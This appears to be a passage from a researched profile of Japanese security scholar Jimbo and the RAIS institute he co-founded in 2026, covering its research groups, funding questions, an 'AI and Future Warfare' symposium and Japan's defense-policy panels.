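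Jimbo recommended that Japan actively consider unmanned systems and robotics because it has long borders, a vast maritime zone and too few recruits. He saw uses for them in patrols, responses to intruding aircraft, supply, battlefield medicine and disaster relief. He also saw a use in missile defense, where machines could separate warheads from decoys and rank threats when an enemy fires more missiles than the defenses can easily handle. But people have the least time to check a machine's judgment in such an attack, and Jimbo did not discuss how to manage that risk.

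At the June 2026 panel meeting, an expert objected to the argument from a shrinking population, though the objection was not aimed at Jimbo. The expert pointed out that Japan's potential opponents also have falling populations and are automating their forces. Japan may still need unmanned systems to make up for a shortage of recruits, but it cannot count on them for an advantage.

Jimbo also wrote that Japan needed to carry research across the "valley of death," where promising work fails to become a usable product. He wanted the National Security Secretariat, ministries, think tanks and companies to consider technology and military plans together. In 2025 he joined panels on military technology at the Trilateral Commission in Washington, on AI and global security in September, and on defense innovation in Delhi. In spring 2026 he helped found an institute for this kind of work.

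### The founding of RAIS

IHJ announced RAIS on April 2, 2026. Jimbo co-directs it with Tomoyuki Furutani, a colleague in Keio's Faculty of Policy Management and a director of IHJ. Furutani has a doctorate in engineering from the University of Tokyo and works on applied statistics, urban engineering and security technology. In the announcement, International House of Japan (2026) described a plan to bring specialists in AI, statistics, engineering, law and economics into security research, advise on policy and train people to work across these fields.

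RAIS has three research groups:

- The AI and security group studies military strategy, AI policy and ways to assess whether AI systems are reliable.
- The technologies, resources and human capital group studies critical technologies and materials, and the skilled people Japan needs.
- The information warfare group analyzes social media, satellite data and other open sources.

Each director signed a message. Furutani described the technical work and promised cooperation with government agencies and with companies "from prime contractors to cutting-edge startups." Jimbo wrote that AI, quantum technology, space, cyber and biotechnology were "transforming the very character of conflict." He wanted RAIS to connect government, industry and universities and to contribute Japanese strategic ideas abroad. The International House of Japan's *About RAIS* calls Furutani its director and identifies Jimbo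 only by his IHJ and API posts. Furutani may therefore handle more of the institute's daily work, although the April announcement names both co-directors.

RAIS overlaps with IOG, which has its own groups on emerging technologies and the international security order. RAIS differs most clearly in its plan to work directly with the defense industry. It intends to form consortia of companies, research institutions and financial organizations, run joint projects with startups and introduce members to one another. Its program manager, Hayato Kaneda, came from business development and has helped start more than 100 companies.

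IHJ has not named RAIS's funders or founding partners, although it named the three business leaders behind IOG when it launched that institute. The omission matters because RAIS plans both to advise on defense policy and to help companies that could profit from that policy. If consortium members pay for the research, readers of its recommendations will need to know who those members are. IHJ's chairman, James Kondo, who led the merger with API, has also been a senior adviser to the AI company OpenAI, according to the United States-Japan Foundation. There is no public evidence that OpenAI supports RAIS.

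### "AI and Future Warfare"

RAIS held its inaugural symposium, "AI and Future Warfare," at The Okura Tokyo on May 14, 2026. Defense Minister Shinjiro Koizumi spoke in the opening session. The discussions followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The views in the International House of Japan's *RAIS Inaugural Symposium "AI and Future Warfare" Event Report* (2026) therefore cannot be attributed to Jimbo.

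Participants in the first session went beyond autonomous weapons to discuss AI's uses in intelligence, logistics, planning and command. They also discussed its dangers, including biased data, accidental escalation, excessive trust in machines and unclear responsibility for mistakes. They concluded that keeping a human "in the loop" is not enough, because that person must also understand how the system can fail. Their conclusion went further than Jimbo's 2022 paper, which proposed no safeguards.

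The second session dealt with procurement. Participants wanted the government to describe a military problem and let companies propose solutions, instead of starting with a long list of specifications. They favored "affordable mass," meaning large numbers of cheaper drones, missiles and sensors that ordinary manufacturers could help produce. They also saw weaknesses in Japan's supply of critical components and a shortage of people who understand both military needs and technology.

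RAIS then began inviting foreign defense startups to meet Japanese companies. On June 24 its guest was Julius Amrit of the Indian company NewSpace Research and Technologies, and the Indian ambassador attended. On July 23 Bettina Weber of 21Strategies, a German defense AI company, spoke about systems that leave final decisions to humans. The photographs from both events show Furutani representing RAIS.

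The Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan invited both directors to a press conference on August 19. The club's notice, *Japan's Security in an Uncertain World* (2026), summarized RAIS's position that the second Trump administration was reshaping its alliances around American leadership in AI, biotechnology and quantum technology, and that Japan had to respond in kind. The summary is in the club's words, but it suggests that RAIS treats AI partly as a source of national power and bargaining strength.

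Jimbo's known statements on AI concern war, the defense industry and international security. He has no known public position on wider questions of AI safety, such as whether developers can control advanced systems or how governments should regulate civilian ones. The nearest sign of interest is the title of the September 2025 panel, which referred to balancing "innovation, security, and global responsibility," but organizers usually choose such titles, so it is weak evidence of his views.

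### The 2026 revision and government posts after 2020

The government plans to revise the three security documents by the end of 2026, and the prime minister's panel is advising on the revision. The minutes of the panel's second meeting, on June 8, list 14 experts. Jimbo is not among them, but his IHJ colleagues Suzuki and Yuichi Hosoya are. Hosoya is a Keio professor, API's director of research and a director of IHJ.

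The panel discussed many of the same subjects as the RAIS symposium. In a written statement, Suzuki described a new kind of warfare combining large numbers of drones with very fast AI-assisted planning. He argued that Japan's defense industry, which plans for peacetime orders, needed spare capacity for an emergency and a way to keep improving its products. Another expert doubted that existing ideas about human control would hold when countless drones or cyberattacks arrived at once, and called for a fundamental debate that included ethics. This concern resembles the "battlefield singularity" Jimbo had described to the Fiscal System Council four years earlier.

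No published biography names a government post for Jimbo after 2020. It is unclear whether he was a member of the Fiscal System Council or a guest when he submitted his paper. researchmap shows five committee memberships that began between April 2025 and March 2026 and were still open in June, but its public listing gives only their dates. One may be the World Economic Forum's Global Future Council on Geopolitics, a private body to which he belongs. The others could include government panels, so he may still be advising the government.
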